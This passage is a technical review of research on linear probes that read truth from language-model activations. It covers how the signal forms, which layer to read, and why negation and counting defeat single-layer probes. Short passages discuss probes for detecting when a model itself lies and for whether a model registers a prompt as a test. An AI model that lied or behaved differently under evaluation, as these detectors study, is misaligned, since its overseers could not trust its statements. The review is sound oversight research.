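The evidence that real text works this way is thin. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, about 2% of the events with a definite label were labeled false, and two events from the same article were both labeled false about twice as often as chance would predict. However, an event was labeled false when the article presented it as not having happened, so "The talks did not take place" counts as a false event even though the sentence may be true. The clustering shows that denials occur together, which is weaker than showing that false statements occur together.

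### How normalization makes truth linear

The simplest model that Ravfogel and colleagues studied has one layer and no MLP. Attention averages the contributions of all the tokens so far, and layer normalization then divides the activation by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers).

Each city and country has its own places in the activation. One place identifies a token in the input, and another holds the prediction for it as the next word. Training produces contributions like these, with every strength set to 1 for simplicity:

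- "Chicago" contributes +1 to the prediction "United States" and −1 to the place that identifies Chicago.
- "United States" contributes −1 to the prediction "United States" and +1 to the place that identifies Chicago.
- "Canada" contributes −1 to the prediction "Canada" and +1 to the place that identifies Toronto, its only city in this small world.

For "Chicago, United States", the contributions cancel, leaving only the country token's own activation, which has a 1 identifying the country and a 1 marking its position in the sequence. Its squared length is 2. For "Chicago, Canada", nothing cancels, and averaging leaves four extra numbers of ½ or −½. Their squares add up to 1, which raises the squared length to 3.

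Before normalization, the number marking the position is 1 for both the true and the false statement. Afterwards it is 1/√2, or 0.71, for the true statement and 1/√3, or 0.58, for the false one. A linear probe that reads only this number, with a cutoff of 0.64, classifies every statement correctly. Ravfogel and colleagues used the swapped-pairs argument above to prove that no linear probe on this token could do so without normalization.

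The model also uses this difference. The activation is shorter after a true statement than after a false one, so dividing it by its length leaves larger values in the components that hold predictions. As a result, the model predicts the second attribute more confidently after a true statement.

### Memorizing first, separating later

In a larger set of experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained every part of the model, including the attention and the token embeddings. With 512 subjects and ρ at 0.99, the model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of 128 examples, but a linear probe still couldn't separate true examples from false ones at that point. The truth signal appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the model became less confident after false statements.

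So for most of that period, the model had memorized the facts perfectly, but truth wasn't yet linearly readable. This order makes sense because the model can't check a statement against a fact it hasn't memorized, and checking helps it little when 99% of examples are true.

Raising ρ delayed the signal, but it still appeared at ρ = 0.999. It never appeared at ρ = 1, where the model saw only true statements. In that case the first statement gave the model no useful information, and the model learned not to attend to it. When the researchers fixed the attention so that the model couldn't ignore the first statement, a truth direction formed even though the model had never seen a false statement.

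### What the small model predicts about depth and size

The mechanism implies that truth can't become readable before recall. It may become readable soon afterwards, because one round of attention and normalization is enough. The right token to probe can also change with depth. In four out of five runs with three-layer models, the model compared the first subject and attribute at the attribute token, and the next layer copied the result to the second subject. One-layer models did the comparison mainly at the second subject. A probe there had an AUROC of about 0.9 in most settings, while a probe one token earlier never got above 0.62.

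These are the AUROCs at the second subject for one-layer models of different widths (the number of numbers in each activation):

| Facts to memorize | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 2,048 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 4,096 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The narrowest models failed completely, and more facts made the task harder at every other width. But doubling the width from 128 to 256 didn't help. The small-model results therefore imply that a network needs a minimum size for a given amount of knowledge, but they are no reason to expect readability to keep improving above that size.

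It also can't show which layer of an 80-layer model is best, or why a signal might fade near the output. *Probing Representational Emergence in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the best layer could change as models improve. The thesis probed eight model families on multiple-choice subjects. Where performance jumped abruptly within a family, the relevant information first became readable at a smaller fraction of the model's depth, but the point where it was most readable moved deeper.

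The artificial world has only one kind of fact, so it doesn't explain why a probe trained on cities should work on anything else. It also has no negation. The signal is closer to a belief than to a measure of the facts, because "true" in this world means whatever usually follows a subject in the training data. A misconception that most texts repeat would count as true.

### What holds in realistic models

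Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with small but otherwise ordinary transformers, with MLPs, trained on English sentences. They paired true sentences with true ones and false with false, using one kind of fact at a time. The models again memorized first and later learned to separate true from false linearly. This shows that the mechanism doesn't depend on four-token examples, but the researchers had built the pairing into the data.

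Llama-3-8B, which was trained on ordinary text, gives better evidence for the incentive. The correct final word of a factual statement was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference-of-means truth direction in layer 11 made the correct word more likely again after false sentences. The model therefore seems to use this direction, or something close to it, to set how strongly its own knowledge affects its predictions.

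Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalization creates the separation in Pythia-6.9B, an open model. The truth signal built up gradually over many layers. Larger models have MLPs, which can make nonlinear comparisons in other ways, so the small model is best taken as proof that a linear truth signal can arise from next-word prediction.

### When the signal appears during training

An untrained network has no truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested this by giving Llama-3.1-8B random weights. Four kinds of probe applied to layer 12 had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on simple statements about animals. With the trained weights, all four reached 1.0.

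To see what happens in between, researchers probe checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B checkpoints sets of four statements and trained probes to tell whether the statements before the last one were true. They also measured how often the model could complete the last statement correctly:

| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC |
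|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The two phases overlap here, probably because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. The AUROC at step 0 was 0.38, although the true value for an untrained model must have been about 0.5, so small differences between checkpoints mean little.

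Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, saw a faster rise when they probed 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7B model, on TruthfulQA and four other datasets. Accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated. They also took a difference-of-means direction from a checkpoint halfway through training and added it to the activations of the finished chat model. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 73%, slightly above the 70% they got with a direction from the chat model itself, so the direction must have stayed fairly stable through the second half of training.

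An early plateau in probe accuracy can be misleading, however. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, studied moral content in checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, another open model. Probes could detect morally loaded words, as in "She betrayed the woman", after 1,000 model training steps. They could detect moral differences that depended on combining milder words, such as lying to protect someone versus lying to humiliate them, only after about 5,000 steps. If truth is similar, a probe that succeeds very early may be responding to particular words.

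Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise a probe could tolerate. This tolerance kept changing after accuracy had leveled off. Deeper layers seemed 7 to 15 times more robust to noise than early ones, mostly because their activations were about eight times larger. After correcting for size, the ratio was about 2.

How soon a fact becomes readable seems to depend on how often the model has seen it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested when a single linear formula could turn the activation at a subject, such as a country, into the model's answer, such as its capital. This tests whether the model can recall a fact, a step before judging whether a statement is true. In OLMo-7B, a formula reliably worked once subjects and answers had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, even early in training.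 GPT-J needed about 2,000 appearances and OLMo-1B about 4,000. Larger models may therefore need fewer examples, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

A model can recall facts well without storing them in a linear format. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but editing the star's activation with the linear formula changed the answer as intended 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data.

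Recall also depends on attention patterns that the model must learn first. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies. The models quickly learned which birthplaces and employers were common, then stopped improving for a long time before they learned facts about individuals. During this plateau, they were learning to attend back to the person's name. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

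Later training that turns a base model into an assistant may adjust these directions without replacing them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared training stages of Olmo models using a probe for whether the model represents a prompt as a test. The probe directions in the three later stages were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. If truth directions shift by a similar amount, a probe trained on a base model should still partly work on the assistant, but training a new one would be safer.

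## Which layer to read for simple facts

Probes for short factual statements perform near chance in the first layers, improve through the middle of the network, and usually get somewhat worse before the end. The best layer is about two-thirds to four-fifths of the way through the Qwen2.5 models and closer to halfway through Llama and Mistral models.

### The Qwen2.5 curves

Wu and Wei trained a last-token probe on every layer of the seven Qwen2.5 models, using 100,000 labeled statements from their truth data. In the first layer, before the model can have recalled the fact, probe error was between 0.40 and 0.48. Across later layers, error fell to a minimum and then rose again at every model size.

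| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Reduction in error compared with the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 0.64 | 0.085 |
| 3B | 36 | 27 | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| 7B | 28 | 19 | 0.68 | 0.049 |
| 14B | 48 | 31 | 0.65 | 0.022 |
| 32B | 64 | 45 | 0.70 | 0.025 |
| 72B | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.018 |

The evidence that the best layer moves deeper as models grow is weak. The largest model, 72B, has the deepest peak, but the 3B model has the second deepest, and the 14B model peaks slightly earlier than the 0.5B one. The rank correlation between size and relative depth is 0.57, and it drops to 0.31 without the 72B model. Seven depths in random order would show a correlation at least as strong as 0.57, in either direction, about one time in five. The 1.5B and 7B models are the cleanest comparison because both have 28 layers. The best layer is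 18 in the 1.5B model and 19 in the 7B model, which has about five times as many parameters.

Reading the best layer instead of the last one reduced error by 0.084 in the smallest model and 0.018 in the largest, but the largest model also had less error to remove. With a million labels, the last-token probe had an error of about 0.26 on the 0.5B model and 0.06 on the 72B model. If the best layers had similar errors with 100,000 labels, the last layers had errors of about 0.34 and 0.08, and reading the best layer removed roughly a quarter of the error in both models.

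The choice of layer affects comparisons between model sizes. By the same rough figures, error fell by 0.20 from the smallest model to the largest at their best layers, and by about 0.27 at their last layers. A study that always reads the last layer will therefore make the benefit of size look bigger. The difference almost disappears on a log scale, because the largest model's error is a little under a quarter of the smallest model's in both cases.

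### Earlier peaks in other models

Li and colleagues were among the first to map where a model represents truth across its layers, using probes on the attention heads of LLaMA-7B. In each layer, the probes on many heads did no better than chance. The best probe was on a head in layer 14 of 32, and the early and middle layers seemed to matter most. However, each probe measured only what a single head adds to the residual stream. The stream keeps earlier contributions, so a probe on the whole activation can keep improving in layers beyond those with the most informative heads.

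Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, found early peaks in the whole activation as well. The data were 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, each followed by a right or wrong one-token answer. One question was whether a retired 68-year-old client should buy high-yield bonds at 8% or treasury bonds at 4%. The probe read the activation at the answer.

| Model | Peak accuracy | Relative depth of peak | Accuracy at last layer |
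|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 74% | 0.41 | 62% |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 79% | 0.21 | 72% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78% | 0.52 | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78% | 0.45 | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 0.47 | 75% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 85% | 0.35 | 76% |

Accuracy dropped by 7 to 12 points between the peak and the last layer. Among the three Llama models, peak accuracy rose with size, although the 13B model is from an older generation than the other two. According to one of Marín's figure captions, the Llama peak moves deeper with size, but the measured depths (0.41, 0.45 and 0.35) don't show this. Peak accuracy typically varied by 5 to 9 points between splits of the data, so the exact location of any one peak is uncertain, but the drop is more believable because it appears in all six models.

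*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) provides the third set of results, from three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit on a small graphics card. The probes separated true from false answers in four datasets of 400 examples each. On TruthfulQA, the hardest dataset, the best layer of each model gave an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.92. Linear probes on the three natural-language datasets worked best at layers 13 to 17 of 32 in Llama, 14 to 18 of 32 in Mistral, and 19 or 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5.

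Compression probably doesn't explain why the Llama and Mistral peaks came early, because it should, if anything, make the signal appear later. *Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that after Gemma-2B was compressed to 8 bits, probes on movie reviews and sarcastic headlines needed deeper layers to reach the same accuracy.

### Why the studies disagree

The simplest explanation is that the studies used different models. Where two studies probed the same family, they mostly agree:

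| Model | Study | Relative depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B to 13B | Marín | 0.35–0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Aiersilan | 0.41–0.53 |
| Mistral-7B | Marín | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | Aiersilan | 0.44–0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Aiersilan | 0.68–0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wu and Wei | 0.68 |

The two studies agree on Qwen2.5-7B even though they used different statements, tokens and amounts of training data, and one probed a compressed chat model while the other probed the base model. It isn't clear why Qwen2.5 peaks later than Llama, and the pattern may not extend to older Qwen models. On a dataset of mixed facts, Jin and colleagues' probes on a 0.5B Qwen model from an earlier generation were right 68.0% of the time at half depth and 66.8% at two-thirds depth.

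Marín and Aiersilan read the model's activations at the answer itself, where the comparison can happen. Wu and Wei read them at the chat formatting after the statement, so the model first has to copy the result there, which takes at least one more layer. This difference in token position should make Wu and Wei's peaks somewhat deeper, but it can't be the main reason for the gap, because Aiersilan found late peaks in Qwen2.5 while reading the answer.

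Reading the wrong token can also remove the signal. Marín tested a seventh model, Qwen2 1.5B, and its probe stayed at 50% accuracy in every layer. According to Marín, the model's tokenizer splits many answers into several tokens, so the activations came from the wrong place. A researcher who didn't check the tokens could easily have concluded that the model was too small to represent the facts.

**Statement type.** Some facts become readable much earlier than others in the same model. Jin and colleagues probed nine models on nine datasets, two of which contained simple facts. The Cities dataset has statements like "The city of Lodz is in the Dominican Republic", while Counterfact covers many kinds of fact. They measured these accuracies in LLaMA-2-13B:

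| Relative depth | Cities | Counterfact |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 48.1% | 48.6% |
| 0.25 | 98.5% | 76.3% |
| 0.50 | 99.3% | 81.2% |
| 0.67 | 99.3% | 77.6% |
| 0.83 | 99.0% | 76.8% |
| Last layer | 99.0% | 76.0% |

A probe for city locations works almost equally well at any layer in the last three-quarters of the network. On Counterfact, accuracy peaks and then falls by five points. False statements about cities are probably easier to detect because they often pair a city with a country on another continent, so a vague association is enough.

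Jin and colleagues used the term "concept depth" for the pattern that harder concepts need deeper layers. To measure difficulty, they asked three chat models to judge the same statements. The models were right 92% of the time on Cities and 71% on Counterfact.

They also concluded that larger models grasp concepts "earlier and better", where "earlier" means that accuracy levels off at a smaller relative depth. They counted accuracy as level when it changed by less than 3% from one layer to the next. The formula they printed picks the deepest layer that meets this condition, which on most curves would be at or near the last layer, so they presumably used a different rule. Some of their accuracies do support the conclusion. For example, a quarter of the way through the layers, probes on Counterfact reached 68% in LLaMA-2-7B and 76% in the 13B model.

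This doesn't conflict with the Qwen2.5 results, because a curve can rise sooner in a larger model without its peak moving. In the multiple-choice results described earlier, the rise and the peak even moved in opposite directions. Larger models may therefore represent facts earlier when measured by the first layer where a probe works, but not when measured by the layer where it works best.

On HaluEval-QA, a dataset of right and wrong answers to questions with a supporting passage, Aiersilan's linear probe on Qwen2.5 did best at layer 19, with an AUROC of 0.997. A small neural network did best six layers later, at layer 25, with a nearly identical 0.998. In Llama, AUROC on the same dataset stayed at about 0.998 from layer 12 to layer 24, so calling any one of those layers the peak is close to arbitrary.

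Small test sets also make it harder to identify the best layer. Aiersilan scored each probe on 80 examples, so an AUROC of 0.91 has a typical error of about 0.03. Layers scored on the same examples share much of that error, but neighboring layers are still hard to tell apart. Aiersilan estimated that using one fixed layer per model (about layer 15 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 20 for Qwen) would lower AUROC by at most 0.02.

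The high plateau may also reflect an easy test. On HaluEval-QA, a measure of how widely the last token spreads its attention in Llama's first layer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.94. A signal that early must come from the answer's wording or how it relates to the passage.

Marín's accuracy fell in the later layers, but AUROC within each of the three subjects stayed almost perfect. That AUROC means little if Marín scored the probes on the same questions used to train them. But both results could also be right. Suppose a probe scores a true and a false answer about finance at 3 and 1, and a true and a false answer about transport at 0 and −2. The true answer scores higher within each subject, so both AUROCs are 1. When all four answers are pooled, the true transport answer scores below the false finance answer, so AUROC drops to 0.75 and no single cutoff classifies all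 four correctly. The later layers might therefore still separate true from false answers within a subject while becoming worse at putting different subjects on a common scale.

*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) makes a similar point about layer research in general. Some studies measure a probe's accuracy, others the similarity between layers or the shape of the activations, so their conclusions about "the best layer" often concern different quantities.

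### Why the last layers read worse

The model uses a token's last-layer activation only to predict the next token. Later tokens can't attend to it, because their attention uses activations from lower layers. Training therefore rewards the model for keeping truth readable in the last layer only if truth affects the next token. In the middle layers, truth can still be useful for computing later layers and later tokens.

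A signal can get weaker in later layers, even though layers only add to the residual stream, because a later layer can add something else along the same direction. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, so a probe on that number has an AUROC of 1. A late layer then adds 2 if the model predicts "The" as the next word and −2 if it predicts "He". True statements now have values of 3 and −1, and false ones 1 and −3. The true statement has the higher value in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC falls to 0.75.

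If another number encoded which word the model predicts, the probe could subtract that word's effect, as it did with fame in the earlier example, but it would need enough labels to learn the correction. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, Wu and Wei had 100,000 labels for 896 weights, which should be plenty, yet the last layer was still much worse than the best one. This suggests that the truth signal becomes less linearly readable there. Marín had only 600 labeled activations for up to 5,120 weights, so some of the drop in that study could come from probes failing to learn the correction.

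The late decline also affects information other than truth. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested activations from several kinds of language model in *Layer by Layer*, using 32 tasks such as classifying texts and grouping them by topic. On average, the best middle layer beat the last one by 2% to 16%, depending on the model, and it was often about halfway through the model. They suggest that the last layer becomes too specialized for the model's training objective.

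To look for the cause, they measured how many directions the activations within a text use. Let pᵢ be the share of the activations' total squared length that lies along the i-th of their main directions. Their measure, a form of entropy, is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If all the activations lie along one direction, S is 0. If they use four directions equally, S is log 4. In models that predict the next token, S drops in the middle layers. The drop is much smaller in BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides. It also appears in image models that predict the next piece of a picture, so Skean and colleagues attribute it to the training objective. The middle layers may hold a compact summary, which the later layers expand into predictions. However, S doesn't show whether truth is part of that summary, and none of the paper's tasks tested for truth.

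Research on multilingual models shows a similar pattern. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of studies comparing models with brain activity, reports that a model's representations of different languages became more correlated until about three-quarters of the way through its layers, then less correlated. The review suggests that the first and last layers handle a particular language and the middle layers handle concepts. A model about to write a French word needs French vocabulary as well as the concept.

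Marín also converted activations at each layer into word probabilities. After a wrong answer, the model's preference between the right and wrong words was usually strongest between 0.85 and 1.00 of the depth. It favored the wrong word, which it had just read, by as much as 11.5 to 1. Marín notes that the model may have detected the error or may have been following the text, and proposes repeating the test with an unrelated word to distinguish the two. Either way, the model's choice of words forms in layers after those where the probes did best.

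Some results show little sign of a decline. In *DePass*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained last-token probes to separate truthful from untruthful prompts in six Llama and Qwen2 chat models, from 1.5B to 70B. They report that accuracy improved with depth, often to more than 90% in the middle-to-late layers. Their prompts came from Counterfact and TruthfulQA, so the facts weren't unusually easy. If the account above is right, the decline should be smallest when the next word depends on whether the statement is true, as when the prompt ends with "True or false?". An easy way to test this would be to compare the same statements with and without that question.

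### Choosing a layer for a new model

The best layer depends on the model family and the kind of statement, so it is worth measuring on each new model. The following procedure suits a last-token probe for simple facts:

1. **Collect statements like the ones the probe will have to judge.** Minimal pairs are best. Divide them into one part for training, one for choosing the layer and one for the final score, and keep both halves of each pair in the same part.
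2. **Fix the token and check it.** Print the token at the chosen position for a few dozen examples. If the probe reads a one-word answer, make sure the tokenizer hasn't split it.
3. **Start with a few depths.** In their main experiments, Wu and Wei mostly tried relative depths of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0. Each of the seven best layers in Qwen2.5 was within 0.05 of one of these. For a Llama or Mistral model, add 0.3 and 0.5. With only a hundred or so labels, stop here, to avoid picking a layer that did well by luck.
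4. **Check the ends of the curve.** If the first layer is well above chance, fix the statements before choosing a layer. The last layer shows how much the choice matters.
5. **With more labels, try every layer around the best depth.** Train each probe several times on different samples of the training data and average the errors.
6. **Choose the middle of the plateau.** Suppose the errors at depths 0.5 to 0.9 are 0.110, 0.092, 0.090, 0.093 and 0.120, and repeated runs differ by about 0.004. The three depths from 0.6 to 0.8 are then effectively tied, and 0.7 is the safest choice because a small shift in either direction would cost little.
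7. **Score the chosen layer once on the final part of the data.** Report the whole curve as well, so that readers can see whether the peak is sharp or flat.

If there is no time to search for the best layer, a reasonable guess for plain facts is two-thirds of the way through the model for Qwen2.5 and halfway for Llama or Mistral. A probe for something else, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested, needs its own search. Statements that involve arithmetic, negation or counting may require reading more than one layer.

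## Why one layer is not enough for harder statements

A layer chosen with plain factual statements can be a poor choice for statements that involve "not", counting or arithmetic. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 8 of 32, the probe was almost perfect on new statements of the same kind but misclassified nearly all the negated ones. Simple sums became readable only in much later layers, and no layer gave a good reading of statements that required counting.

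### From single facts to counting

Poulis and colleagues used nine sets of true and false statements that take more and more steps to check. The six factual sets all rely on knowing which cities are in which countries, so the harder ones don't need rarer facts.

| Set | What it takes to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Boston is in the United States. |
| F1 | One fact and "not" | The city of Boston is not in Australia. |
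| F2 | Two facts | It is the case both that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Munich, Athens, Dortmund, Paris, Beijing. |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Munich, Boston, Athens, Paris, Berlin, Beijing. |
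| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

Each probe read the last token and was tested on new statements from the set it had trained on. On F0 to F3, the probes were almost perfect by the early to middle layers. On the arithmetic sets, they began to work only in much later layers, presumably because the model has to compute 37 + 15 before it can compare the result with 52. On F4 and F5, the probes also began to work late, and they did not work very well, with AUROC on F4 reaching only about 0.75.

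With two cities, the model can solve F3 without counting, by checking each city separately and combining the answers, as in F2. To find where the difficulty begins, Poulis and colleagues made the list longer, one city at a time. AUROC dropped when they added a third city, but a fourth and a fifth made little further difference. This suggests that the difficulty comes from counting rather than from the length of the list.

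An AUROC of 0.75 may reflect the model's failure to count correctly rather than a belief the probe can't read. By the earlier arithmetic for partial knowledge, a model that could judge 29% of the F4 statements and had no idea about the rest would produce an AUROC of 0.75 even if its beliefs were perfectly readable. Poulis and colleagues leave the comparison with the model's own performance to future work. The same difficulty appeared in all four models they tested, but the largest has only 9 billion parameters. The F4 probe also had to fit 4,096 weights using 1,400 training statements, so more labels might have helped.

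Counting statements are also hard for a linear probe to classify, even if the activation contains both the true count and the stated count. For the claim "exactly 2", lists with one, two and three German cities give differences of −1, 0 and 1 between the true count and the stated count. The true statement falls between two false ones, so no cutoff on a weighted sum of the counts can separate it from them. The arithmetic sets have the same structure, since their false answers are too high or too low by 1 to 10. A linear probe can succeed only if the model also represents whether the two numbers match.

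Training on a somewhat harder task didn't solve the problem. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of about 0.6 on F4, and one trained on A2 had about 0.65 on A3.

### How "not" reverses a probe

Between layers 4 and 10, the probe trained on plain city statements had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. Chance would give 0.5, so the probe was consistently ranking false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements.

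Marks and Tegmark had suggested an explanation for failures like this. An early layer may represent how closely two things are associated, such as Paris and France, before the model has taken "not" into account. A close association means that a plain statement is true, but that "The city of Paris is not in France" is false. A probe trained only on plain statements cannot learn this difference.

Association fits the early probes' results better than sentence polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated), which is what Poulis and colleagues say the probes capture. None of the training statements contained "not", so a direction that registered only polarity couldn't have separated them.

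Let association be 1 when the city and country belong together and −1 when they don't, and let polarity be 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. Truth is the product of the two. A linear probe can't multiply association by polarity, so a later layer has to do it.

### Two directions and a change of balance

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, set out to build a lie detector that would not fail on negated statements. They described truth in the activations with two directions. A general direction, t_G, points from false to true whether or not the statement contains "not". A polarity-dependent direction, t_P, points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones. If τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is the polarity, the part of the activation that depends on truth is

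τ t_G + τp t_P

Plain statements therefore separate along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. Suppose that the two directions are perpendicular and have lengths g and h. A difference-of-means probe trained on plain statements then gives scores proportional to g² + h² for true plain statements and g² − h² for true negated ones. The cosine similarity between the plain and negated truth directions is (g² − h²) / (g² + h²). Here are three cases:

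| g | h | Score, true plain | Score, true negated | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −3 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |

False statements get the same scores with the opposite sign. In all three cases the probe is perfect on plain statements. On negated statements, it confuses true with false in the first case, can't tell them apart in the second, and is perfect in the third. Its accuracy on plain statements therefore can't show which case applies.

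Llama-3.1-8B goes through all three as depth increases. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations lies along each direction. At layer 7, the share was about 0.38 for t_P and 0.09 for t_G. At layer 12, both were about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G had the larger share and t_P's share was shrinking. Variance is proportional to squared length, so if t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between the plain and negated truth directions was about −0.62 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12.

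Marks and Tegmark had already seen the same change in LLaMA-2-13B. They plotted the activations for plain and negated city statements along the directions in which they varied most. In early layers, the direction from false to true for plain statements was opposite to the one for negated statements. Around layer 12 the two directions were at right angles, and in later layers they lined up. Because this was a different model and didn't involve training a probe, the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one experiment.

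*Truth is Universal* reports that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace across the LLaMA and Gemma models tested. For the 8B Llama, Bürger and colleagues analyzed layer 12, where the two directions that span this subspace happen to be about equally strong. A few layers earlier or later, one direction dominates. This weakens the paper's claim, because the subspace is better understood as a stage in the model's processing than as a fixed feature of how it represents truth. Even at layer 12, the two directions account for only about two-thirds of the truth-related variance.

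They chose the layer where the variance between true and false statements was largest compared with the variance within each group. This ratio measures how far apart the groups are, but not whether one direction separates every kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues found that the ratio also peaks at different layers for different tasks.

The detector is better supported than the claim about universality. It learns t_G and t_P separately from labeled plain and negated statements. *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on 52 scenarios in which the model itself lied or told the truth. Logistic regression reached 79% on the same scenarios. Separating t_P from t_G helps at layer 12 because both are strong there. At a later layer, an ordinary probe might do nearly as well.

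t_G itself may not be general. In an Alignment Forum discussion of the paper, one reader suggested that t_G might combine several narrower features, such as one that flips when the text is in French. A probe trained only on English would then fail on French, just as a probe trained on plain statements fails on negated ones. One author replied that they couldn't rule this out, though t_G had worked on new topics, new statement types and statements that ended in other punctuation. The worry is reasonable, since t_P also looks like a general truth direction until somebody tests it on negated statements.

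Depth doesn't explain every failure with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann's below-chance scores on negated facts came from the last layer, where the general direction should dominate. The cause could be their nonlinear classifiers, their older model or their more varied facts. Even so, the result means that later layers can't be assumed to handle negation without testing.

Poulis and colleagues compared the truth directions that probes found at different layers. For F0 to F3, the directions varied widely in the early layers, then became much more alike after a sharp change in the middle of the network. For A1 and A2, the change came at the same layer where AUROC suddenly rose. For A3, F4 and F5, the direction kept changing from layer to layer. A probe trained at one layer can't be expected to work at another before the directions have stabilized.

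### Asking the model to judge

In the experiments so far, the model read only a statement. Poulis and colleagues repeated them with the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it.

For A1 and A2, AUROC now rose gradually instead of jumping at a particular layer, and it peaked only in the final layers. The question made little difference for F0, F1 and F2, where AUROC was almost perfect by the middle layers in both versions. The question delayed the signal for F3 and weakened it for A3, F4 and F5.

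The late peak for arithmetic fits the earlier explanation for the usual decline near the output, because the prompt ends with "Answer:", so the next word depends directly on whether the statement was true. A probe that reads the final token may be detecting the answer the model is about to give rather than a judgment it formed while processing the statement. A lie detector must distinguish the two, although they should agree when the model is honest.

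The truth directions with and without the question had low cosine similarity. Directions from differently worded questions, such as whether the statement was "TRUE or FALSE", were very similar to each other. Probes trained without a question also did worse when the question was added, especially on sums at the layers where arithmetic truth first becomes readable. On F0 and F1, they failed at only a few layers and then recovered.

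Two control prompts, which had as many tokens as the original and also ended with "Answer:", help identify the cause of the change. One began with the meaningless phrase "Green table running bright". Its AUROC curves looked much like those without any prompt, so the extra tokens alone don't explain the change. The other began with "Read the following sentence", which shifted the directions but didn't reproduce the full effect. Asking for a judgment therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of just giving an instruction.

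In the Llama models, asking the model to judge also helped probes trained on sums carry over to F0 to F2, where they separated true from false almost perfectly. Without the question, they carried over only to a limited extent. Perhaps the model converts arithmetic and geographic judgments into a common form when both require the same kind of answer. But the question didn't help with F3 to F5, and in the Gemma models the improvement appeared mainly when probes trained on F3 to F5 were tested on the simpler facts.

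Extra context changes the directions too. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth directions for statements with and without added context, in four models and on four datasets. The directions were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in the middle ones. Context also generally increased the distance between true and false statements. If the text around a statement will vary, a middle layer is therefore a safer choice than an early one. If the prompt will contain a question, the training examples should contain it too, because Poulis and colleagues also found low similarities in later layers.

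### Combining several layers

When the best layer depends on the kind of statement, a probe can read several layers instead of one. The simplest method is to train a separate probe on each layer and average their scores. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) included this method in their study of lie detection, *Telling FIBS*. They used six layers, spaced evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, and left out any layer whose probe had a training loss of 0.6 or more. A probe that always outputs 50% has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, so this rule removes layers whose probes learned almost nothing.

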